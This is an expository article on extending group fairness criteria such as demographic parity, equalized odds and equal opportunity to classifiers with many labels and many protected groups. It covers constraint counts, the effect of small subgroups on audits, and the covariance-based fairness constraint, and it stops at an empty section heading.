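# Extending Group Fairness Constraints from Two Labels and Two Groups to Many

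## What group fairness asks of a classifier

A classifier is a rule that gives each case one label from a fixed list. A bank's classifier marks loan applications "approve" or "refuse", and a hospital's might mark patients "urgent", "routine" or "no care needed". Most classifiers compute a score for every label, usually an estimated probability that the label is correct, and then output the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs on which the top two scores tie. An applicant close to it would have received the other decision if her income had been slightly different.

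Group fairness is a family of conditions on a classifier. Each requires a statistic, such as the share of applicants a bank approves, to be equal across protected groups, meaning people who share a sex, a race or some combination of such attributes. The main alternative, individual fairness, requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly, so somebody first has to define "similar". Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, say group fairness dominates partly because it is easier to compute. A known weakness of group fairness is that a bank could equalize approval rates by approving the qualified members of one group and the unqualified members of another. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, trace this objection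 to the paper that introduced individual fairness.

### Two labels and two groups

Let Y stand for what a loan applicant would really do (1 for repay, 0 for default), Ŷ for the bank's decision (1 for approve, 0 for refuse) and A for the applicant's group, a or b. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the bank approves. Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

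P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced two criteria that also take Y into account. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and, separately, among people who would default (the false positive rate):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

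Equal opportunity keeps only the equality for y = 1. People who would pay back a loan must have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, but the chance may differ between groups for people who would not pay it back.

Some invented numbers show how the three come apart.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approvals among them | 64 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
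| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Approvals among them | 6 (30%) | 10 (20%) |
| All approvals | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) |

This bank satisfies equal opportunity, since 80% of repayers in each group get a loan. It violates equalized odds, because defaulters in group a are more likely to get a loan than defaulters in group b, and it violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. The two groups' confusion matrices, which have a row for each true label and a column for each predicted one, show all of this. Group a's matrix has 64 approvals and 16 refusals in the row for repayers, and 6 approvals and 14 refusals in the row for defaulters. Equalized odds holds if the two groups' matrices are the same after dividing each row by its total. Demographic parity depends only on the column totals of the original counts.

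If the bank refuses two more defaulters from group a, equalized odds holds, with 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters approved in each group, but the overall approval rates are 68% and 50%. A group's overall rate is the average of its approval rates for repayers and defaulters, weighted by their shares of the group. When those shares differ between groups, the bank can equalize the overall rates while keeping equalized odds only by approving repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make its decisions useless.

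One therefore has to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, while equalized odds always permits one. But a perfect predictor reproduces the recorded labels, which past discrimination may have shaped. Grazioso and colleagues therefore recommend parity-type criteria where the true label is missing or untrustworthy, and warn that equalized odds can perpetuate bias in that label.

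### One score, one threshold per group

With two labels, the two probabilities add up to one, so a single score R contains all the information the classifier provides. The bank approves an applicant whenever R exceeds a threshold t, and the decision boundary is the set of applicants with R = t. As the bank lowers t, it approves applicants in descending order of score, and a group's approval rate rises from zero to 100%. Every target rate has a threshold that achieves it, provided the scores do not bunch up at a single value. To achieve demographic parity, the bank sets a common target rate and gives each group the threshold that meets it.

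This is also the best the bank can do. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved it for pretrial detention, where the score is the risk that a defendant commits a violent crime if released. Whatever share of each group a court must detain, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest defendants in that group, which means setting a threshold for each group. With no fairness condition, the best rule is one threshold for everybody. Under parity, a court might detain white defendants at a risk of 0.1 and Black defendants only at 0.2, so two people with the same risk could be treated differently. For that reason, a single threshold can also be considered equal treatment.

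Equal opportunity works the same way, with the true positive rate in place of the approval rate. Equalized odds is harder because the bank must match two rates with only one threshold per group. Moving the threshold changes both rates together, along the ROC curve, and the curves of two groups may meet only at the useless ends, where the bank approves nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. Each group gets two thresholds. Applicants above the upper one get the loan, applicants below the lower one do not, and the bank decides the rest by a weighted coin flip. Mixing two thresholds makes it possible to reach pairs of rates below a group's curve, so the bank can pick any pair that lies under all the curves. As a result, it must classify everyone as badly as it classifies the group its score predicts worst.

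The loss from imposing a fairness constraint depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues calculated it for 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, four racial groups and a lender who makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. As a share of the maximum profit, a single threshold for all groups earned 99.3%, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single threshold, however, Black applicants who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian ones.

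Thresholds still work with four groups instead of two, because each group still has one score and its own threshold. A third label disrupts this approach because there is no longer a single ordering of patients. If a hospital raises the score for "routine", for example, it takes patients from both "urgent" and "no care needed". *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as one from matching single rates to satisfying coupled constraints, where a correction for one label disturbs the others.

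### Many labels and many groups

On paper, by contrast, two of the definitions extend with almost no effort. Hardt and colleagues had stated equalized odds generally from the start, as the condition that Ŷ and A are independent once Y is known, which makes sense for any number of labels. Let Y and Ŷ now range over K labels and A over G groups. Demographic parity becomes

P(Ŷ = k | A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | A = b), for every label k and every two groups a and b,

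and equalized odds becomes

Equalized odds requires that P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, A = b) for every true label j, every predicted label k and every pair of groups a and b.

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions, while equalised odds requires this separately for each true label, so that each row of the confusion matrix, expressed as proportions, is the same across groups. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) note in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* that these conditions reduce to the usual binary ones when there are only two labels, because the rate of one predicted label then determines the rate of the other.

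Exact equality is rarely attainable on real data, so most methods allow a tolerance, which papers define differently. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) limits the gap between any two groups. Zhang and colleagues limit the gap between each group and the whole population, so a tolerance of 0.05 under their definition can leave two groups 0.10 apart.

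Having more than two labels also softens the conflict between the two criteria. Grazioso and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equalized odds can then hold together, under strict conditions, even when the groups differ in their true labels. For example, suppose two groups have the same proportion of healthy patients but different mixes of urgent and routine ones. A classifier that recognises healthy patients but cannot tell urgent from routine at all can satisfy both criteria while still providing some information about the true labels. The conditions are strict because the classifier must be unable to distinguish between the labels whose proportions differ across the groups.

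Neither general definition mentions a favourable label, which is useful because some tasks don't have one. Loan applicants want approval, and credit tiers run from better to worse. But a healthy patient doesn't benefit from being labelled "urgent", and a classifier that sorts biographies into occupations has no favourable label, since calling a surgeon a nurse is an error and so is the reverse. Dentcheva and Tian observe that "true positive" and "false positive" also lose their plain meaning until someone chooses one label as positive.

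Equal opportunity depended on that nomination, and here the extension stops being automatic. One option is to keep it: choose a label that matters, say "urgent", and equalize the rates for people who truly belong there. *MIFair*, a 2026 framework for measuring fairness, allows this as well as a version that covers every label. The usual choice, which Xian and Zhao call multiclass equal opportunity, is equal recall for every label:

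P(Ŷ = k | Y = k, A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = k, A = b), for every label k and every two groups

Recall is the share of people with a given true label who receive that label, so the condition equalizes the diagonals of the confusion matrices. It is a reasonable criterion, but it does not simply extend the old one to more labels. When K is two, it requires equal recall for repayers and for defaulters, which is equalized odds. With three or more labels, it is weaker than equalized odds because it does not constrain which wrong labels people receive. For example, a hospital might recognize 80% of urgent patients in both groups, but label the remaining 20% "routine" in one group and send them home in the other. Recall would be equal, but few people would call the result fair.

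Whether that matters depends on the use. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, consider a college that sorts students it has already accepted into regular admission, a scholarship or an honours programme. Every outcome is good, so equal recall may be enough. For predictions of how soon a released offender will commit another crime, they want the whole matrix to be equal across groups, because predicting three years when the truth is one is a much worse mistake than predicting three when it is two. They also define an intermediate criterion, which adds a condition on each group's overall rates of false detection but lets one kind of error offset another. Grazioso and colleagues list equal opportunity as "Not generalizable" and call equal recall "diagonal equality" instead. The separate name seems right, given how differently the condition behaves at K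 = 2, though most papers still call it equal opportunity. Researchers also disagree about how best to measure disparities across many labels.

### Where to intervene, and what the rule may use

An engineer can try to meet one of these criteria before, during or after training. Before training, she can change the data, for example by giving more weight to examples from a group that the model tends to misclassify. Any learning algorithm can use the changed data, but Xian and Zhao caution that such changes do not generally guarantee a fair model. During training, she can add the criterion to the objective as a constraint or a penalty. This gives her direct control but requires specialised optimization and a training run for each attempt.

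The last option is post-processing, which changes the model's outputs but not the model itself, as the group thresholds do. It takes little computation, and it works on a model that the engineer bought and cannot retrain. Xian and Zhao cite constructed examples in which post-processing does worse than constrained training because the available models are too limited to estimate the true probabilities. They also cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt in which post-processing achieved the better balance of accuracy and fairness on real data. An engineer can also combine the stages.

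To apply group thresholds, the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides. A rule that uses this information is called group-aware, and one that doesn't is called group-blind. Even if the rule is group-blind, the engineer needs group membership in her data to measure or correct a disparity. Leaving group membership out of the decision also doesn't make a rule fair by itself. A ZIP code can stand in for race, as in the simulation in Stanford University's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, so a model without a race column can still treat racial groups differently.

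The same leakage of group information through other features makes group-blind corrections possible. Xian and Zhao predict the missing group from the other features and use that prediction to adjust the scores. Where the features reveal the group well, group-blind and group-aware corrections are nearly the same. For example, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) includes a decision algorithm that produced group-specific thresholds without ever using the group as an input.

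## How many boundaries and constraints there are

In work on fair classification, "the number of constraints" has at least three meanings, all distinct from the number of decision boundaries. For example, a hospital classifier that sorts patients from four groups into "urgent", "routine" and "no care needed" has 3 boundaries, or 12 if each group has its own rule. Equalized odds imposes 18, 24, 36 or 54 conditions on this classifier, depending on how one writes them.

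### Boundaries between labels

Every pair of labels has its own boundary, where the two scores tie. Each of the K labels pairs with K − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so the number of boundaries is

K(K − 1)/2

Each pair of labels has one boundary, so there is 1 boundary for two labels, 10 for five, and 378 for the 28 occupations in BiasBios, a dataset of biographies on which Xian and Zhao test their method. With G groups, a group-aware rule can draw different boundaries for each group, which makes G times as many.

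The formula gives an upper limit on the number of boundaries. A tie between "urgent" and "no care needed" affects nobody if "routine" scores higher than both wherever the tie occurs. When labels are ordered, as credit tiers are, and the classifier works from a single underlying score, only neighbouring labels meet, so at most K − 1 boundaries matter. The boundaries also can't move independently, because a few numbers added to the scores shift all of them. The number of boundaries is therefore a poor measure of how much an engineer has to tune, but it better indicates the side effects of tuning, since raising one label's score moves its boundaries with all K − 1 others.

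### Comparing every pair of groups

G groups form G(G − 1)/2 pairs. Demographic parity compares every pair on each of the K labels, so its definition, written out literally, contains

K × G(G − 1)/2

comparisons. Equalized odds compares whole confusion matrices, which have K² entries, and so contains

K² × G(G − 1)/2

The hospital's four groups form six pairs, which gives 18 comparisons for demographic parity and 54 for equalized odds. Equal recall for every label uses only the K diagonal entries, so it also requires 18 comparisons.

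These formulas become awkward as the number of groups, G, grows. Eight groups form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120, and G rises quickly when an audit combines several attributes.

### One centre value instead of every pair

Xian and Zhao avoid the pairs with a small trick. Let u_a be the share of group a that the hospital labels "urgent", and let α be the tolerance. They add one variable, q, and require every group's rate to lie within α/2 of it. This is equivalent to the pairwise condition:

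|u_a − u_b| ≤ α for every a and b, if and only if some q satisfies |u_a − q| ≤ α/2 for every a.

If all the rates lie within α/2 of q, no two of them are more than α apart. The converse holds because q can be the midpoint between the lowest and highest rates. For example, if the four groups' rates are 30%, 32%, 35% and 38%, and α is 10 percentage points, then setting q to 34% puts every group within 4 points of q, which is inside the limit of 5.

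Comparing each group with a shared centre instead of with every other group reduces the number of comparisons for each rate from G(G − 1)/2 to G, but adds one variable per rate. With eight groups, the number falls from 28 to 8. It stays at three with three groups, and rises from one to two with two groups.

Xian and Zhao keep all K labels, so their program has GK conditions for demographic parity and GK² for equalized odds. Each condition becomes two inequalities in the solver, an upper bound and a lower bound. Equalized odds on BiasBios, which has two genders and 28 labels, therefore requires 2 × 2 × 28² = 3,136 inequalities.

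Some of these conditions are redundant if parity is exact. A group's rates for the K labels add up to one, so groups that agree on K − 1 labels also agree on the last. Leaving out one label gives

G(K − 1) conditions for demographic parity, and G·K(K − 1) for equalized odds.

When the constraints allow a tolerance, leaving one label unchecked is safe only if there are two labels. With five labels, if group a receives each of the first four 5 percentage points more often than group b, it receives the fifth 20 points less often. An audit of the first four labels would find no gap above 5 points.

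Zhang and colleagues measure each group against the whole population. This also gives GK and GK² conditions, but the population rate, unlike a free centre, cannot be moved to the midpoint between the groups' rates. If 90% of patients are in a group with an "urgent" rate of 30% and the other 10% are in a group with a rate of 38%, the overall rate is 30.8%, which is 7.2 points below the smaller group's rate. A limit of 5 points from the population rate forbids this, but the same limit around a free centre of 34% permits it. Halving the tolerance therefore does not make the two versions interchangeable.

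### Equations that do not repeat one another

Exact parity needs fewer equations still. If group a matches group b and group b matches group c, nobody has to compare a with c, so G − 1 equalities per rate are enough. Together with the redundant label, this leaves

(G − 1)(K − 1) equations for demographic parity, and (G − 1)·K(K − 1) for equalized odds.

One can check the second formula by counting free entries. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) describes a classifier by a K × K confusion matrix for each group, with GK² entries in total. Dividing each row by its total makes the row sum to one, which leaves GK(K − 1) free entries. Under equalized odds, all groups share one matrix, which has K(K − 1) free entries. The difference is (G − 1)K(K − 1).

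The formulas match published counts for two labels. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) writes demographic parity for G groups as G − 1 linear constraints. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) counts two constraints for equalized odds with two groups. Equal recall needs (G − 1)K equations because the diagonal entries come from different rows and have no fixed sum. At K = 2, equalized odds needs the same number because the two criteria are then equivalent.

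| Quantity | Formula | K=2, G=2 | K=3, G=4 | K=5, G=8 | K=28, G=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, one rule for all | K(K−1)/2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 378 |
| Boundaries, one rule per group | G·K(K−1)/2 | 2 | 12 | 80 | 756 |
| Every pair of groups, demographic parity | K·G(G−1)/2 | 2 | 18 | 140 | 28 |
| Every pair of groups, equalized odds | K²·G(G−1)/2 | 4 | 54 | 700 | 784 |
| Shared centre, demographic parity | G(K−1) | 2 | 8 | 32 | 54 |
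| Shared centre, equalized odds | G·K(K−1) | 4 | 24 | 160 | 1,512 |
| Independent equations, demographic parity | (G−1)(K−1) | 1 | 6 | 28 | 27 |
| Independent equations, equalized odds | (G−1)·K(K−1) | 2 | 18 | 140 | 756 |

The rows for a shared centre leave out the redundant label. With it, the last column would read 56 and 1,568.

The number of demographic parity constraints grows with the product of labels and groups, provided one compares each group with a common centre or counts only independent equations. This is a common summary of how constraints grow in general, but the numbers of boundaries and equalized odds constraints grow with the square of the number of labels, K. For 28 occupations and two genders, demographic parity requires 27 independent equations and equalized odds requires 756.

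How much the number of boundaries and constraints affects computation depends on the method. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* notes that even with two labels, a brute-force search for one threshold per group quickly becomes infeasible. With 100 candidate values per threshold and eight groups, there are 10^16 combinations. One method in Xian and Zhao's experiments searches a grid of correction weights, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so they had to cap the grid. By contrast, a modern solver routinely handles a linear program with a few thousand inequalities. The harder problem is estimating the rates in all these conditions from data.

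### How many people stand behind each rate

To estimate a group's recall for one label, an auditor can use only the people in that group who truly have that label, which is to say one cell. With 10,000 people, five labels and eight groups there are 40 cells, and the average cell has 250 people. The standard error of a rate p in a cell of n people is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If recall is 0.8, its standard error is about 0.025 in a cell of 250 people and about 0.13 in a cell of 10. The standard error of the gap between two cells of equal size is √2 times as large. To measure a gap to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 490 people in each cell, or nearly 20,000 in all, even if they are spread evenly.

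Demographic parity also needs less data. It ignores the true label, so each rate is calculated over a whole group, which has 1,250 people on average in this example. Adding labels adds rates to check but does not divide the groups further.

Real data are seldom spread evenly. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) drew samples of different sizes from a dataset of occupations and measured gender gaps in the predictions. The test set contained 41 predicted surgeons for samples of 10,000 people and 903 for samples of 120,000. In the smaller samples, the gap in recall for surgeons usually favored one gender but sometimes favored the other. For small samples, the study recommends a simpler indicator based on all the predicted surgeons, not just the correctly predicted ones.

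This problem also arises with only two labels if there are many groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) includes a credit-risk benchmark with about 285 subgroups. The training data average about 53 people per subgroup, fewer than 12 of whom have the positive label.

Noise in small cells also has a direction once an auditor summarizes many groups in one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries, such as the largest deviation from the average, exaggerate the disparity. For the variance of a rate across groups, the error has an exact form:

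expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Suppose a classifier has a recall of exactly 0.8 in all eight groups. With 250 people in each cell, the gap between the highest and lowest measured recall will be about 7 percentage points on average. With 10 people in each cell, it will be about 35 points. An engineer who sets a tolerance of 5 points would adjust a classifier whose true recall is already equal across groups, and would probably reduce its accuracy.

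Lum and colleagues found a case of this in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. Some of its groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. The disparities between groups were statistically significant under the ordinary estimates, but not after the researchers corrected for the exaggeration.

The opposite error, missing a real disparity, is at least as easy to make. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* simulated data with a gap of 15 percentage points, which a statistical test confirmed in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. When the test doesn't confirm a gap, the paper advises auditors to treat the subgroup as unresolved, not as fairly treated, and to look for other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works. That seems right, although it protects the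 smallest groups least.

If a group is small enough, no outcome would be convincing evidence of unfairness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how lopsided the decisions must be before an auditor can conclude anything. For instance, if a bank refuses half of all applicants and all four members of a small group, chance alone would produce that result one time in sixteen, or about 6%. This misses the conventional 5% standard, even though the bank refused everyone in the group.

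Having many conditions also makes fairness harder to test. An auditor who tests 140 equations at the 5% level should expect seven false alarms from a perfectly fair classifier. Stricter tests produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the real gaps. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) proved in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. If a test samples people at random, reliably detecting whether the largest gap exceeds a fixed size requires a sample that grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Their theorem concerns two labels. When every true label has its own recall, the label-group cells take the place of the groups, which suggests that the required sample grows in proportion to KG.

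Benchmarks with only two groups can hide all this. When *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* kept only the two largest racial groups in five census datasets, models without any fairness correction already had disparities below 0.1 on four of them, and below 0.01 on two. The disparities were much larger with four groups. A method can therefore look successful on a two-group benchmark even if it barely reduces disparities.

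### A bound without the number of labels

One recent theorem seems to contradict this. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study models that look fairer on their training data than on new data. They trained neural networks on COMPAS, a set of American criminal records used to predict reoffending, with ordinary training and with three kinds of fairness penalty. All of the networks overfitted in this sense, especially with few training examples, and some penalties doubled the discrepancy that ordinary training produced. They then derived an upper bound on the discrepancy, mainly for two labels. They also extend the argument to more labels, and the number of labels does not appear in the resulting bound.

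The extension measures disparity between two groups as follows. For each true label, take the two groups' rates for every predicted label, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. Then add the results for all the true labels. If one person in the data is replaced by another, this total changes by at most

2/(n_min + 2)

where n_min is the size of the smallest cell. One person can shift only one person's worth of probability, however many labels there are. The rest of the argument follows the two-label case, where the expected discrepancy for a training set of n people is at most

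√(2n × E[1/(n_min + 2)²] × I)

Here E is an average over possible training sets, and I is the mutual information between the model and its training data, roughly how much the model has memorized.

The formula doesn't contain K, but the bound still depends on K through n_min. Two groups and K labels make 2K cells. If these are equally large, n_min is n/(2K), and the bound becomes approximately K√(8I/n). For the same amount of memorization, doubling the number of labels doubles the bound, and returning it to its original value takes four times as much data. Averaging the disparity over the true labels would cancel this growth, but equalized odds has to hold for each true label separately, and the average can be small even when the disparity for one label is large.

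Uneven cell sizes raise the bound more. With 10,000 people, five labels and two groups, equal cells of 1,000 give a bound of about 0.14√I. If the smallest cell has 10 people, the bound is about 11.8√I, more than eighty times as large.

Laakom and colleagues' theorem compares the disparity in the training data with the disparity expected in a fresh sample of the same size, not with the true disparity in the population. Both measurements contain the noise that inflates gaps in small cells, and that noise does depend on K. For example, if a classifier treats two groups identically and each group's cell has 10 people, the measured disparity averages about 0.18 when the classifier gives each of two labels half the time, and about 0.35 when it gives each of five labels a fifth of the time. A model that has memorized nothing would show this false disparity equally in training data and new data,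 so comparing the two would correctly show no overfitting. The theorem also covers only two groups, and Laakom and colleagues leave attributes with more than two values to future work.

Xian and Zhao prove a bound that is closer to what a hospital would want to know, namely how far the true gap can exceed the tolerance after their correction. K does appear in it. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, the excess is at most about

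(1/p_min) × √(K·M·log K / N)

where N is the number of people used to fit the correction, M is the number of groups that the criterion compares, and p_min is the smallest such group's share of the population. For demographic parity, M is G. For equalized odds the groups are the cells, so M is GK, and p_min is at best 1/(GK). Keeping the bound constant then requires N to grow like G³K⁴ log K, so that doubling the number of labels calls for more than sixteen times as much data. This is a worst-case guarantee and probably very pessimistic. It is also optimistic in one respect, since it takes the underlying probabilities as known.

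The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for their training method looks milder than it is, because the number of labels appears explicitly only inside a logarithm. The bound also multiplies the sampling error by a factor that, for equalized odds, rises as a cell's share of its group falls. With K equally common labels, that factor is proportional to K.

Based on their theory, Laakom and colleagues propose balancing the training batches, with half of each batch drawn from each of the two groups. On COMPAS, with gender as the attribute and 2,500 training examples, this cut one method's demographic parity gap on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 and another's from 0.098 to 0.008. A third method barely improved, from 0.136 to 0.126. The natural extension to equalized odds would balance the cells instead of the groups. With 40 cells, a batch of 256 people would include about six from each, and a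 cell of 10 would supply the same 10 people repeatedly.

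## Constraining the distance to the decision boundary

An approval rate depends on how many people fall on one side of the decision boundary, which makes it hard for a training algorithm to use. If the algorithm moves the boundary slightly and nobody crosses it, the rate stays the same and gives no information about which direction would help. When somebody does cross, the rate jumps. The rate is also not a convex function of the classifier's parameters, so the algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but far from the best.

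Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the count with an average distance. Let d(x_i) be person i's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the approved side. Let z_i be 1 if the person belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise, and let z̄ be the group's share of the N people in the data. The decision-boundary covariance is

(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i)

A little algebra turns this into

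z̄(1 − z̄) × (mean distance inside the group − mean distance outside it)

The two means are therefore equal when the covariance is zero. For a linear classifier, Zafar and colleagues take d(x) to be θᵀx, the sum of the features weighted by θ. The covariance is then θ multiplied by a fixed vector, the difference between the groups' average features. It is linear in θ, so limiting it to between −c and c leaves a convex set of permitted weights. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint by replacing the jump in the count with a straight line.

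Logistic regression estimates the probability of approval as 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)). The constrained version is

minimize −Σ log P(y_i | x_i, θ), subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) θᵀx_i ≤ c

The objective is also convex, so a standard solver finds the best weights that satisfy the constraint. Group membership appears only in the constraint, so the resulting rule is group-blind.

θᵀx is the distance to the decision boundary multiplied by the length of θ. Halving all the weights therefore halves the covariance without changing any decision, so training can meet a positive tolerance c partly by shrinking the weights, which makes the predictions less confident. The objective discourages this but doesn't prevent it, so a given c doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in approval rates.

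### Results on two labels

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the work, tested the constraint on 4,000 simulated people. Ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 87% and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. With a tight constraint, the acceptance rates were 50% and 51%, and accuracy fell to 74%. In a second dataset, where group and label were more closely related, the constraint changed the acceptance rates from 21% and 87% to 47% and 46%. Accuracy fell to 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

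On the Adult income data, the unconstrained classifier had an accuracy of 84.6% and predicted a high income for 8% of women and 26% of men. Tightening the constraint narrowed this gap but lowered accuracy somewhat. Separate thresholds for men and women did slightly better, but require gender at decision time. When Zafar and colleagues let their own classifier use gender too, it reached 83.9% accuracy with a gap of 9 percentage points. Separate thresholds reached 82.8% with a gap of 1 point, or 84.0% with a gap of 7.

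Race in Adult has five values, so they replaced it with five yes-or-no variables and gave each its own covariance constraint. As they tightened all five constraints together, the shares of each race with a positive prediction became nearly equal, with what they call a modest loss in accuracy. The exception was "Other", which they say in a footnote was too rare, at 0.8% of the data, for an accurate estimate of its covariance. The group has 353 people, about 247 of them in each training set. Their explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, since the data include only 435 American Indians and they don't mention the same problem for that group in the footnote.

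The method also handles criteria that use the true label. To equalize error rates, the journal version computes the covariance over misclassified people only. This constraint is no longer convex, so the solver may miss the best solution. On COMPAS, the unconstrained classifier had an accuracy of 66.4%, with gaps between Black and white defendants of 18 points in the false positive rate and 29 in the false negative rate. Constraining both rates cut the gaps to 2 and 3 points and lowered accuracy to 65.4%. The thresholds of Hardt and colleagues achieved similar gaps with an accuracy of 63.2%.

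### Extending the constraint to K labels

Both versions of *Fairness Constraints* say that the ideas "can be easily extended to m-ary classification" (more than two labels), but neither works out the extension. The algebra is easy for linear scores.

Give each label k its own weights and score, s_k(x) = θ_kᵀx, and let the classifier choose the label with the highest score. The boundary between labels j and k is where s_j(x) = s_k(x), so the margin s_j(x) − s_k(x) can play the role of the signed distance. Each group g then has one covariance for every pair of labels. If v_g(k) is the covariance between membership in g and the score for label k, the covariance for a pair is

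C_g(j, k) = v_g(j) − v_g(k)

There are G·K(K − 1)/2 of these, or 12 for the hospital with three labels and four groups. Most are redundant if all of them must be exactly zero. Within a group, it is enough to compare each label with one reference label, say "no care needed". If "urgent" and "routine" both match the reference, they also match each other. That leaves K − 1 equations per group. Everyone belongs to exactly one group, so the covariances for any given margin add up to zero across the groups, and the last group's equations follow from the others. The total is

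(K − 1)(G − 1) linear equations

The number of equations is the same as for exact demographic parity, 6 for the hospital and 27 for BiasBios. The equations are linear in the weights, so logistic regression with K labels remains convex.

How much the constraints restrict the classifier depends more on the groups than on the labels. Each equation prevents the classifier from using one direction in feature space, the direction in which a group's average differs from the overall average. The same G − 1 directions are excluded for every pair of labels. With 15 features, 4 groups leave 12 directions, but 16 groups would generally leave none, and the classifier would have to give everybody the same label. Small groups make this worse because each still removes a direction, even though the average of ten people differs from the overall average mostly by chance.

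Allowing a tolerance weakens the reduction. Suppose an engineer limits each label's covariance with the reference to c. "Urgent" could then be at +c and "routine" at −c, which puts them 2c apart. The guarantee for a pair therefore depends on whether it includes the reference label, which is an arbitrary choice. She could constrain every pair directly, but the midpoint trick that Xian and Zhao use for groups also works for labels. Give each group a free number q_g and require

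|v_g(k) − q_g| ≤ c/2 for every label k

This limits every pair to c with only GK conditions. The conditions also have to cover all G groups, because an omitted group's covariance can be as large as those of the others combined.

The same c is also much looser for small groups. A group's covariance is its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its mean margin and the overall mean. In the Adult dataset, a c of 0.01 would allow a gap of about 0.012 for white people but about 1.3 for the "Other" group. In logistic regression, a gap of 1.3 multiplies the odds by more than three. Zafar and colleagues largely avoid this by scaling their tolerances to the covariances of the unconstrained classifier. An engineer could also divide each covariance by the group's share.

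### Equal averages with unequal rates

The larger problem is that the constraint equalizes averages, while demographic parity is about counts. Take two groups of three applicants with these distances from the boundary:

- group a: −1, −1, 2
- group b: 1, 1, −2

Both means are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the bank approves one third of group a and two thirds of group b. The journal version gives a similar example, in which one woman far above the boundary offsets five women just below it. The covariance is zero even though the classifier accepts 17% of women and 50% of men.

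Zafar and colleagues say that zero covariance doesn't guarantee equal rates. Equal rates don't always imply a covariance near zero either, even in a large sample, although the paper says they do. Suppose half of each group is at −1, and the other half is at 1 in one group and at 5 in the other. The bank approves 50% of both groups, but their mean distances are 0 and 2. A constraint on the covariance can therefore rule out a classifier that already satisfies demographic parity.

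With more than two labels, a label can do well on average and never win. Here are the scores of three patients in each of two groups:

| | Urgent | Routine | No care needed | Label received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, patient 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Urgent |
| Group a, patient 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Routine |
| Group a, patient 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No care needed |
| Group b, patient 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Urgent |
| Group b, patient 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Urgent |
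| Group b, patient 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | No care needed |

Every label has a mean score of 1 in both groups, so every pairwise covariance is zero. But group a receives each label equally often, while two thirds of group b receive "urgent" and none receive "routine".

Replacing the averages with exact counts at each pairwise boundary would not solve this. Suppose the classifier's scores rank the labels urgent, routine, no care needed for half of group a, and in reverse for the other half. In group b, the ranking is routine, urgent, no care needed for half the group and the reverse for the rest. For every pair of labels, each group is then split evenly over which label scores higher. Yet half of group a receives "urgent" and nobody in group b does. The classifier assigns the top-ranked label, and pairwise counts don't determine how often each label ranks first. This second problem cannot arise with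 two labels, because they have only one boundary.

### How large the gap is in practice

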